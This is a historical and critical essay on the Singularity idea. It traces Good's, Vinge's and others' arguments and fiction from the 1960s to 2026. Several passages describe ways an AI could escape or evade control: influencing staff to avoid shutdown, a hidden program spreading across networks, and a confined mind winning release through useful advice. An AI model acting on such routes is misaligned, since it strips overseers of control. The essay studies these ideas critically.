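The attribution comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, and he asked readers for help. It does not appear in Good's 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence, where it would have fit naturally. Good may well have said it, since it sounds like him, but the evidence is Vinge's recollection some thirty years later.

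The rule suits an intelligence explosion because each new machine can expect a superior of its own. The first ultraintelligent machine might spare people in the hope that the second will spare it. F-2 in "The Last Evolution" breaks the rule by dissolving F-1, and is nearly dissolved itself.

Vinge liked the rule but admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. A machine's kindness to people does not cause its successor to be kind to that machine. The successor might imitate it, or might see kindness to inferiors as a general practice worth continuing, but a selfish successor has no reason to do either.

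A further difficulty arises if the series of machines ends. The last machine has no superior to fear, so the rule gives it no selfish reason for kindness. The machine before it can foresee this and expects no mercy, so it has no selfish reason either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier machine, including the one that decides what to do with us. The hope remains plausible only if no machine can be sure that it is the last, or if the machines care about their inferiors for some other reason, in which case they would not need the rule.

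### From survival to extinction

Good continued to discuss ultraintelligent machines in public, for instance in a January 1979 interview in the magazine *Omni*. His last known statement about them was in a private note from 1998, which the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good wrote the note when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and the organisers asked him for a biography. He submitted one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

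In the note, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, and attributed it to the Cold War. He wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He reasoned that international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and added that he thought we were lemmings.

The evidence for this is limited but fairly good. Barrat got his copy of the biography from Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant since 1980 and gave the eulogy at his funeral. She remembered the change of mind before she found the document. Barrat thinks probably nobody else knew the biography existed, and he names no other witness. The IEEE Computer Society's online biography of Good does not mention the reversal. But Barrat quotes the passage instead of relying on Pendleton's memory. The passage also repeats a remark from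 the 1965 paper, that man would probably construct the "deus ex machina in his own image", as one would expect if Good wrote it. Virginia Tech holds a large collection of Good's papers, where a historian might be able to confirm the change of mind.

Barrat, who says he had always grouped Good with the optimists, exaggerates the change when he calls the note a U-turn. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In 1998 he still only "suspects". He seems to have lost his faith in cooperation. He had once imagined a single machine under the United Nations, and then press-button peace, but now he expected rivalry between countries to decide the outcome.

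Butler had used much the same argument in *Erewhon*, but competition leads to the outcome Good feared only if governments doubt the danger or each expects its own machine to obey. Suppose that two countries each score 3 if neither builds the machine and 2 if both do. If only one builds it, that country scores 4 and the other 1. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 2 instead of 3. But these scores apply only if a country keeps control of the machine it builds. If any such machine would take over and leave everyone with 0, neither country could gain by building one.

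Competition explains only why people would build the machines. Whether the machines then took over would still depend on their motives, as Good had argued in 1970. A country in a race has less time to get those motives right.

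## Vinge's fiction and his first statement of the Singularity, 1966 to 1992

Good wrote about a separate machine that people would build and then have to control, whereas Vinge began with people connecting their own brains to computers. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that in 1962, during his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with such a connection. He described the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the part about a chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee first.

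### "Bookworm, Run!"

Campbell bought the chimpanzee story and published it in *Analog* in March 1966. Norman Simmons is a chimpanzee whose brain has a wireless link to a computer hidden in a maze of secret tunnels under Michigan. The scientists want to find out whether a similar link could give people an encyclopedic memory. They used the government's central computer to program Norman's computer and never disconnected the two, so Norman finds that he can remember anything in the government's files. Within six weeks he has absorbed them all, about $10^{15}$ bits. Then he learns that the penalty for unauthorized use of the secrets is death, and he runs for Canada.

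Norman has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and is as loyal as a child, yet General Pederson, who commands the tunnels, cannot switch him off. Norman was afraid of punishment, so he erased the location of his computer from the only set of plans, and searching the tunnels would take years. Good argued in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine could protect itself from being switched off by gaining influence over its staff. Norman protects himself with a single deletion, and only to stay out of trouble. The staff had a warning when the files' daily output rose ten-thousandfold, from $10^{10}$ bits to $10^{14}$, but most of the technicians blamed a mechanical error.

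The scientists' only remaining safeguard is distance. The mathematician Dunbar expects Norman to become confused about fifteen miles from the tunnels, because signals between his brain and the computer will take too long. But light covers fifteen miles in about 80 millionths of a second, less than a tenth of the time a single nerve impulse lasts, so the delay would be too short to confuse him.

Pederson is less worried about Norman than about the humans who will be amplified next. He complains that the project is "taking control away from people and giving it to others", and asks what those humans will be like. Amplifying a person's intelligence would make everyone else depend on that person's motives, even though it can seem safer than building a machine mind because the result is still a person.

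### Campbell's refusal

Vinge later wrote a story about a human with superhuman intelligence, and Campbell rejected it. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), Campbell wrote in his rejection letter, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Some kinds of superior intelligence are easy to fake in fiction. Norman's is mostly memory, and an author with a good library can look up anything Norman remembers. An author can also spend a week on a reply that a character gives in a second, or start from a solution and build the puzzle around it, as detective writers do. He can even say that a character cured cancer without describing the cure. But he can't write out a plan better than any he can think of, because he has to think of it to write it.

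Campbell had faced the same difficulty in "The Last Evolution". F-2 tries to probe the white globe's mind and fails, so Campbell never has to describe what is in it. So his note is too strong if he meant that nobody can write about superhuman minds at all, but right if he meant that nobody can show one thinking. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists several ways authors have got round the problem, such as showing the effect on an animal first, as "Bookworm, Run!" does, or telling the story through characters who remain more or less human.

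### "True Names"

Vinge got the idea for "True Names" (1981) from a conversation with a stranger. In 1978 or 1979, he was using his university's computer from home by modem when someone began typing messages to him. Each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge finally said that he couldn't talk any longer because he was a personality simulator, then broke the connection. He told Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*, that afterward he felt he had just lived a science-fiction story.

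In "True Names", hackers meet under false names in an imaginary world on a global computer network. One of them, the Mailman, never appears in person. He answers by teleprinter, often after a long delay, and recruits other hackers by offering them real political power. Two hackers, Mr. Slippery and Erythrina, discover that the Mailman is a program. The National Security Agency had written it years before to protect government computers, then cancelled the project and left a copy running by mistake. It replies slowly because it doesn't have enough computing power to imitate a person in live conversation.

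Good expected a dangerous machine to be far cleverer than people, and Campbell's machines worked much faster than people do. The Mailman shows that a slow machine could also be dangerous. If it needed an hour to compose what a person would say in a minute, it would give itself away at once in a live conversation, but nobody would notice by letter. It can also take over more computers, which make it faster and better at taking over others. This feedback loop requires the Mailman only to be competent at taking over computers, not to design anything, whereas Good's machine has to be a better engineer than any human.

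The main danger that "True Names" adds is concealment, because people cannot switch off a program if they do not know it is running. The Sirians of "The Metal Horde" knew they had built a thinking brain, and Good's argument about the off switch assumed that people would know which machine to switch off. A growing program uses computing that somebody pays for, so its victims may notice it, though the technicians in "Bookworm, Run!" noticed and drew the wrong conclusion.

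Mr. Slippery and Erythrina beat the Mailman by taking over much of the world's computing power themselves. This briefly makes them superhuman, and they are tempted to stay that way. Erythrina turns out to be an old woman who is gradually moving her personality into what remains of the program. Vinge's heroes become as powerful as the dangerous machine they defeat, so the world is safe only because they are decent.

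### The *Omni* column

Vinge told Blaschke in a 2003 interview, *Vernor Vinge*, that he first used the word "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the column's central passage as the earliest known use of the word in this sense.

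In that passage, Vinge predicts we will soon create intelligences greater than our own. Human history will then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". He believes this prospect already haunts a number of science-fiction writers, because they can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. A writer setting a story more than a century ahead, he says, needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

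Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. The function $1/x$ has a singularity at $x = 0$, where it has no value, and it grows without limit as $x$ shrinks towards zero. When a physical theory gives a result like this, it has usually reached the limit of what it can describe. The theory of gravity does so at the centre of a black hole, where "our ability to predict the future would break down", as Stephen Hawking put it in a remark quoted by the Long Now Foundation. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he meant a place where the rules profoundly change. He was not claiming that anything would become infinite.

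In the passage, Vinge asserts that greater intelligences are coming soon but gives no argument. Good had given one in 1965, and Vinge told Blaschke that Good's paper did "a very clear-cut job" with these ideas. Vinge did have a reason for thinking the result would be unknowable, which he gave in a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes: "the creative impetus would not be from us".

This is Campbell's objection applied to history. If an author can't write down a superhuman mind's plans, a forecaster can't either. But forecasting an outcome doesn't always require knowing the plan. A beginner who plays the world chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the champion. He can still safely predict that he will lose, because he knows the champion wants to win. So whether the future after the Singularity is impenetrable depends largely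 on whether we know what the new minds will want, which is the question of motives that Good kept returning to.

If the strongest form of the claim were true, nobody could say whether the Singularity would be dangerous or wonderful. Vinge's later wording is weaker and easier to defend. In the 2005 talk, he said only that what comes after the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than the results of earlier technical advances.

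His evidence from science fiction is also weaker than it looks, because writers may struggle with the far future for reasons unrelated to it. But writing a story tests whether an author's assumptions fit together. Vinge saw that the many writers who had filled the galaxy with starships but left computers no cleverer than people needed to explain why the computers had stopped improving.

### Von Neumann's singularity

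Von Neumann had used the word "singularity", or something like it, at least 25 years before Vinge. In his obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam mentions a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that we seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living as they do now.

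That sentence is the obituary's only evidence. In it, Ulam paraphrased a conversation without dating it or making clear which of the two men chose the word. He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 that he had written his first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes (Ulam, 1957).

If the phrase was meant technically, it was well chosen. The function $1/x$ is enormous in magnitude on both sides of $x = 0$ when $x$ is close to it. The function $e^{1/x}$ has an *essential* singularity there and behaves much more wildly. Its behavior depends on the direction of approach, and it is about 22,000 at $x = 0.1$ but about 0.00005 at $x = -0.1$. If $x$ can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often in any region around the singularity, however small.

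Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann seems to have been worried about ordinary technology. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in 1955, he argued that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for the technical progress taking place in it. Industry's room to spread into new territory had previously provided a safety factor, he argued, but that room was running out.

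Vinge said in 2001 that von Neumann's idea was "not quite the same thing" as his own, in which the fundamental cause was technology creating something smarter than human beings. Von Neumann's singularity would not happen if progress slowed down or people adapted well to it. Vinge's could happen even if progress were slow, as long as it eventually produced a superhuman mind. If machines never surpass people, Vinge was wrong, but change could still become too fast for people to cope with.

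People soon confused the two ideas. In a story Marc Stiegler published in *Analog* in April 1989, a character credits the Singularity to Vinge but describes von Neumann's idea, a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us.

### *Marooned in Realtime*

In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided describing the Singularity by having his characters miss it. They spend it inside "bobbles", fields in which no time passes. When they come out, at various dates after 2250, Earth's cities are in ruins and everybody else is gone.

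The survivors argue about the cause. Some blame an alien attack, others think humanity destroyed itself, and one man believes it was the Second Coming. The astronauts Della Lu and Tunc Blumenthal think people became so intelligent that they left for some other kind of existence. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* suggests that Vinge favours this explanation, though he never confirms it. The evidence is the speed of progress just before the disappearance. In the early twenty-third century, one slightly superhuman group learned to distil antimatter from the sun and to build a time machine, and two years later a slightly more intelligent group found these projects boring.

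This evidence is not conclusive, because the survivors would find an empty planet after either a departure or an extermination. People who can handle that much antimatter can also kill themselves with it, and rapid progress makes both explanations more likely. To tell which happened, the survivors would need traces that only one would leave, such as the remains of weapons or a message from those who left. Vinge gives neither them nor the reader anything decisive.

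Even if Lu and Blumenthal are right, humanity may not have survived. Vinge told Kelly that a person who became a million or a billion times greater would resemble his old self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. He said this began to sound like death, and Kelly replied that it sounded like birth.

Vinge also thought that the Singularity might explain why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox. Other civilisations may have become too strange for us to interact with, much as the people in the novel did. This would explain the lack of signs only if nearly all superhuman civilisations become hard to detect. A civilisation that stayed at its star and used much of the star's energy should be easier to detect than ours.

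### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has superhuman minds, called Powers, as well as starships and human heroes. To fit them all into one story, Vinge changed the laws of physics. The novel's galaxy has four zones, and the limit on intelligence rises with distance from the centre.

| Zone, from the centre outwards | What is possible there |
|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Not even human intelligence |
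| Slow Zone, which includes Earth | Human intelligence, but no superhuman minds and no travel faster than light |
| The Beyond | Travel faster than light, and much cleverer machines |
| The Transcend | Powers |

Vinge described the zones to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress". Most of the action takes place in the Beyond and the Slow Zone, among characters readers can understand. The zones hold back progress, as the nuclear war does in the *Omni* column, but they let Vinge keep his interstellar civilisations. He admitted that a realistic space opera now needs "almost fantastical assumptions".

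The story begins when human researchers open an archive at the lower edge of the Transcend. They follow its instructions without fully understanding them, and wake a hostile Power that had slept for five billion years. The Power goes on to destroy, or rather absorb, millions of civilisations, in the words of SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. The researchers build a local network for the work and believe it is safe, but the archive doesn't need to escape the network because they carry out its instructions. They continue because every step seems to give them something valuable.

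Most Powers in the novel take little interest in lesser beings, so the one in the archive is an exception. That is not very reassuring. If each new Power had only a 1% chance of being hostile, to choose a number, the chance of at least one hostile Power among a hundred would be

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

People stop the hostile Power without outwitting it, using an ancient device called Countermeasure that no human understands. The device pushes the Slow Zone outwards until the Power is inside it and can no longer think as it did. This also strands a vast number of civilisations that relied on travelling faster than light.

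## Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published a year earlier, he had invented new laws of physics to keep superhuman minds away from Earth.

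### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network may wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

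Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But he said that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so they are not fully independent. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of success. If all four are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. If the first three succeed or fail together, and only the fourth is independent, it is 75%.

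Vinge based his date on hardware too, because computers had improved at a steady rate for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much hardware is enough, and experts' estimates of that differed by a factor of ten million. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap would close in 15 years and the larger in 50, so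 computers would match the brain in about 2007 or 2042.

Most of the participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10 to 40 years, or 2002 to 2032. Vinge's range is very similar but ends two years earlier. It should have been later than Moravec's, because Vinge also expected many false starts with the software, so that machines would wake up only some time after the hardware had overtaken the brain.

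### The argument from simulation

Good had argued that machines would design better machines, and Vinge added a reason to expect this to happen fast. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change by letting the animal live or die. People can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that computers running such "what if's" much faster than brains can would take us as far beyond our past as we are beyond the lower animals. He expected that developments once thought to be a million years away would probably come within a century.

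A simulation, however, is only as accurate as the knowledge that goes into it. An engineer can test a thousand bridge designs on a computer because people have already measured the strength of steel. Nobody knows the human body well enough to replace drug trials with simulations. Faster simulation should therefore speed up some subjects, such as chip design, much more than others, at least until someone has done the slow experiments those other subjects need.

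Vinge later distinguished two speeds of transition. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as a change that takes years, so that people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, one experiment works and transforms the world in hours. Gizmodo quotes the two reasons he gave in a 2008 essay for thinking a hard takeoff possible: the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread rapidly across the Internet in 2003, and the rise of humans among the animals. Neither case shows something improving itself within hours. Slammer only copied itself, which it could do quickly because the vulnerable computers were already there, and humans took hundreds of thousands of years to become far more capable than other animals.

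### Why the machine would not be a tool

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including its proviso that the machine be docile. He thought Good had captured the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

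The comparison leaves out the fact that rabbits did not make us and had no say in what we want, whereas people will build the first ultraintelligent machine and can try to influence its motives. A more intelligent being can serve a less intelligent one if it has the right motives. Parents are far cleverer than their baby, for example, but most serve it for years because evolution has made them want to.

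Vinge was still right that "tool" is the wrong word for an ultraintelligent machine. Its owner would have to wonder what it wants, as no one does with a hammer, and would depend on its goodwill as a baby depends on its parents'.

### Why he thought prohibition would fail

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. His example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which Campbell had serialised in *Analog*.

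Butler had argued from competition in *Erewhon*, and Vinge used the same argument against legislation. The argument is weak in the extreme case he chose, because no country gains by building a machine it cannot control. It is much stronger for small steps, because each advance is profitable and nobody can tell which will be the last safe one. A government that stops early therefore gives up a definite gain to avoid an uncertain danger.

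Whether a ban could work also depends on how easily people could cheat. Governments could agree to inspect buildings full of rare chips if the machine needed that much hardware, but they could not inspect every home computer if it ran on one. Vinge didn't discuss this, although he expected the breakthrough to come from hardware, which is easier to inspect than ideas.

In 1998 Vinge described how a race to superhuman intelligence might end. Two countries each believe that the first to achieve it will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

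### Confinement and rules

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and were dangerous. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he argued that people could still use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them, and examining their results.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to exchange only limited data with masters who think a million times more slowly. Each minute of the masters' time would give the prisoner almost two years to think. Vinge argued that the prisoner, within a few years of his own time, could come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

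He argues more generally that people keep such a machine because they want to use its answers, and every answer they use gives it some influence on the outside world. They can check the answers they understand, but the machine is most valuable for answers they don't understand.

The comparison with a prisoner fails in one respect, because a machine's keepers can slow its thinking by limiting its hardware. They could also erase its memory between questions, or ask only questions whose answers a simple program can check, such as requests for mathematical proofs. All of these precautions make the machine less useful, so a rival who skips them gets more out of his. Confinement may therefore be possible, but Vinge needs competition to explain why people would not accept a less useful machine to achieve it.

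Vinge openly relied on competition when he discussed rules like Asimov's. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less capable than one without them, and that people would choose the more capable machine. But buyers don't always choose capability over safety. No airline wants a faster plane that sometimes crashes, because the airline would lose its passengers and its reputation. Buyers prefer the dangerous product mainly when most of the danger falls on other people. This would be the case with a machine that might harm everyone, since its owner would get most of the profit and bear only a small share of the risk.

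Vinge regretted this conclusion because he found Asimov's dream wonderful. He imagined a willing slave, a thousand times as capable as its owner, that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time to itself.

### What he feared besides extinction

The prisoner in Vinge's example thinks like a human being, only faster. Vinge called this *weak superhumanity*. He used *strong superhumanity* for a mind that is also better in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superhuman minds assumed the weak form, and that people should think about the strong one.

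Vinge wrote that a world ruled by such minds could be "pretty bad". Extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening. Superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability, inside devices or as parts of larger minds, and these might be the closest thing to humans that remained. Some might only process signals and be more like whales than people. Others might be very human, except for a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today.

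It is unclear why a superhuman engineer would use a self-aware mind to process signals when something simpler would do. The fear is more plausible if the work needs humanlike abilities, or if copying a human mind turns out to be easier than designing a new one.

Vinge was uneasy even about the best outcome, in which people become superhuman and live as long as the universe allows. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, so an immortal would have to keep growing. He told Kelly this was like pouring a thimble of blue dye into larger and larger bodies of water, where the dye would still show in a swimming pool but not in the Atlantic.

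At the end of the essay, Vinge suggested that the new era would be too different for our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. But cruelty doesn't become acceptable when minds exchange data faster. If the enslaved components in his worst case can suffer, enslaving them would be a familiar kind of wrong.

In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge looked for a gentler kind of competition than the one between animals. Bacteria swap genes, so the losers' solutions survive. When one company beats another, the loser's staff and knowledge usually end up elsewhere. He hoped that superhuman minds would compete like this, by merging and splitting instead of killing. But unlike a bankrupt company's employees, a mind that merges with another may not remain the same individual. Vinge admitted that a world without lasting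 selves would still be frightening.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that joining people to computers was probably "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than building a machine mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He claimed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He therefore thought ordinary research on networks and interfaces was more important, and possibly wilder, than the researchers realised.

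Several of Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted computer access that doesn't tie people to one spot, which smartphones now provide, and software that users could guide as well as take advice from. Others involved the nervous system, such as a direct link to the brain, which would greatly help people paralysed by strokes even if it carried only 100 bits a second. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes with extreme precision. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

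He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For some years such teams beat computers playing alone, but as the programs improved, the human partners had less and less to add. Amplification makes people superhuman only while they still contribute something the computer lacks.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but he concluded that it would not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", which had also been General Pederson's worry in "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. This comparison omits affection and pity, which people also inherited and which a mind built from scratch would lack unless its makers managed to put them in.

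### The exchange of September 1998

Five years later Vinge defended the claim that people cannot know what follows the Singularity. Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, but Good did not. Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

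In earlier conversations, Vinge had found that people mostly doubted whether machines could reach human intelligence. These commentators readily accepted that they could, but many rejected his claim about unknowability. Hanson attacked the idea that we would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands us. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general.

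In the open discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether an insect is as helpless as the comparison suggests. The programmer Hal Finney observed that butterflies avoid people and that lice live well on us. They know nothing about our thoughts, but they predict the few things about us that matter to them. We might be able to do the same with superhuman minds. Bostrom pointed out that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought we could predict a good deal from the values that the creators of superhuman minds gave them.

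Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he now defended a milder one, that progress driven by superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human being. It might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, who makes decisions based on vast amounts of unconscious work.

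This was a large concession. We could understand the decisions of such a mind roughly as we understand those of a well-informed head of government, even if we couldn't follow the analysis behind them. The concession also answers Bostrom's worry, because people who can foresee something have a reason to prepare for it.

Hanson accepted the milder claim but questioned the timing. He wrote that most people would agree our descendants may become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. In reply to two other critics, Vinge had offered only his argument from simulation. Hanson countered that argument by pointing out that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much.

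Finney answered that computers may make little difference until they pass some threshold. He had a point, since people still had to set up every simulation and interpret the results. But his reply also meant that no evidence gathered before the threshold could count against Vinge's claim, and nobody could say where the threshold was.

On 16 September, during the discussion with Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff from a network of many small processors first. His second possibility was that no Singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines. Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing but would not elaborate on them or defend them. The complaint is fair, because Vinge never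 explained the order of his list. He said he hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be "ever so much safer".

### If the Singularity does not happen

In the 1993 essay, too, Vinge had described how the Singularity might fail to happen. He wrote that the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose might be right that machines cannot think, or that neurons might be as powerful as the pessimists at the workshop suspected. In that case, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its increasingly complex design. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. The result would probably look like a golden age, but progress would end.

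By 1998 Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle to the Singularity. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a half-serious rule that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this rule, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount of effectiveness, so a computer a thousand times as powerful gains about ten such increments, and one a million times as powerful gains about twenty.

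The rule would not prevent a runaway by itself. Let $S$ be the effectiveness of software and $H$ the power of hardware, with $a$ and $b$ as constants. Suppose that software designs the hardware, and that better software raises the hardware's percentage growth rate in proportion:

$$S = a \ln H, \qquad \frac{d \ln H}{dt} = b\,S \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dS}{dt} = ab\,S$$

If machines can take over the work of designing hardware, software improves exponentially despite Murphy's Counterpoint, but if people design the hardware and double its power at regular intervals, software improves only linearly. Vinge had already named machines taking over design as the condition in 1993.

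In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described in more detail how the Singularity could fail to arrive. He imagined a period he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow them to continue. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts wander their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

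He then sketched three long-term futures without a Singularity. In one, the great powers return to threatening each other with nuclear destruction. In another, the population shrinks peacefully and everyone lives well. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, which he found much more plausible than the peaceful version. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space for protection. Reaching orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, and he urged people to reject any human spaceflight programme that did not aim to cut that cost at least tenfold. In 1993 he had expected a golden age if the Singularity did not happen, but now he thought that such a future might be no safer than one with a Singularity.

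Vinge still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. This compares the Singularity only with other non-catastrophic outcomes, so someone who gives catastrophe a 60% chance, the Singularity 25% and everything else 15% could say the same.

### The forecast in late 2026

In a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) said that friends kept asking whether the Singularity was on schedule, and he stuck to his dates. The thirty years he had given in the abstract ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. He had also written that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, which is about four years away. Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

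He also named signs by which people could tell in advance whether the Singularity was coming or failing.

| Sign | Named in | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | 1993 | Present, but uneven |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993 | Not evident across the economy |
| Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | 1993 | Hard to measure |
| Biological methods replace conventional software engineering | 1998 | Present in AI |
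| The best research groups no longer run short of researchers | 1998 | Beginning at AI companies |
| Hardware levels off because nobody can automate its design (failure) | 1993 | Absent |
| Failed software reduces demand for better hardware (failure) | 2007 | Absent |

Vinge's most accurate prediction was about biological methods. He wrote in 1998 that if people got results from powerful hardware by unpredictable, lifelike methods instead of ordinary engineering, the Singularity was probably on its way. He thought that in ten or fifteen years, biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Fourteen years later, an artificial neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the most capable AI systems are now large neural networks that researchers train instead of programming line by line. The success of these methods removes the obstacle he considered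 most likely, though it doesn't show that superhuman intelligence must follow.

Vinge was nearly right about hardware, but for the wrong reason. Single processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but this was because of heat, and manufacturers kept improving performance by running many processors side by side. Demand for chips has grown enormously since.

Vinge seems to have been wrong about the route to superhuman intelligence. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI, and thought the Internet might reach superhuman intelligence first, but AI systems separate from humans have advanced furthest. The Internet helped in a way he did not predict, by supplying the text from which language models learn.

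It is not yet clear whether machines will surpass people at work that machines still do badly, such as leading open-ended research, or whether the recent acceleration can sustain itself. Vinge's later definition requires superiority "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which no present system comes close to achieving.

Vinge did not make entirely clear what would make his forecast correct. In one passage of the 1993 essay he calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and in another he says its essence is the intellectual runaway. If machines surpass people by 2030 but progress does not run away, his forecast will be right by the first definition and wrong by the second.

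## How the arguments reached AI researchers, and the objection that they are fiction

In November 1984, a new edition of Vinge's *True Names* came out with an afterword by Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. Minsky was responding to the dangers in Vinge's fiction well before Vinge presented his essay at a NASA symposium in 1993.

### Minsky's afterword

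Minsky expected that programming as people knew it would end. People would tell a computer what they wanted in ordinary terms, or by giving examples, and an intelligent program would write the code. He thought this carried serious risks. People often don't know what they want, because a mind has no core with pure and consistent wishes. And the more freedom a program has to choose how to carry out a request, the more easily it can do so in a way the person never intended.

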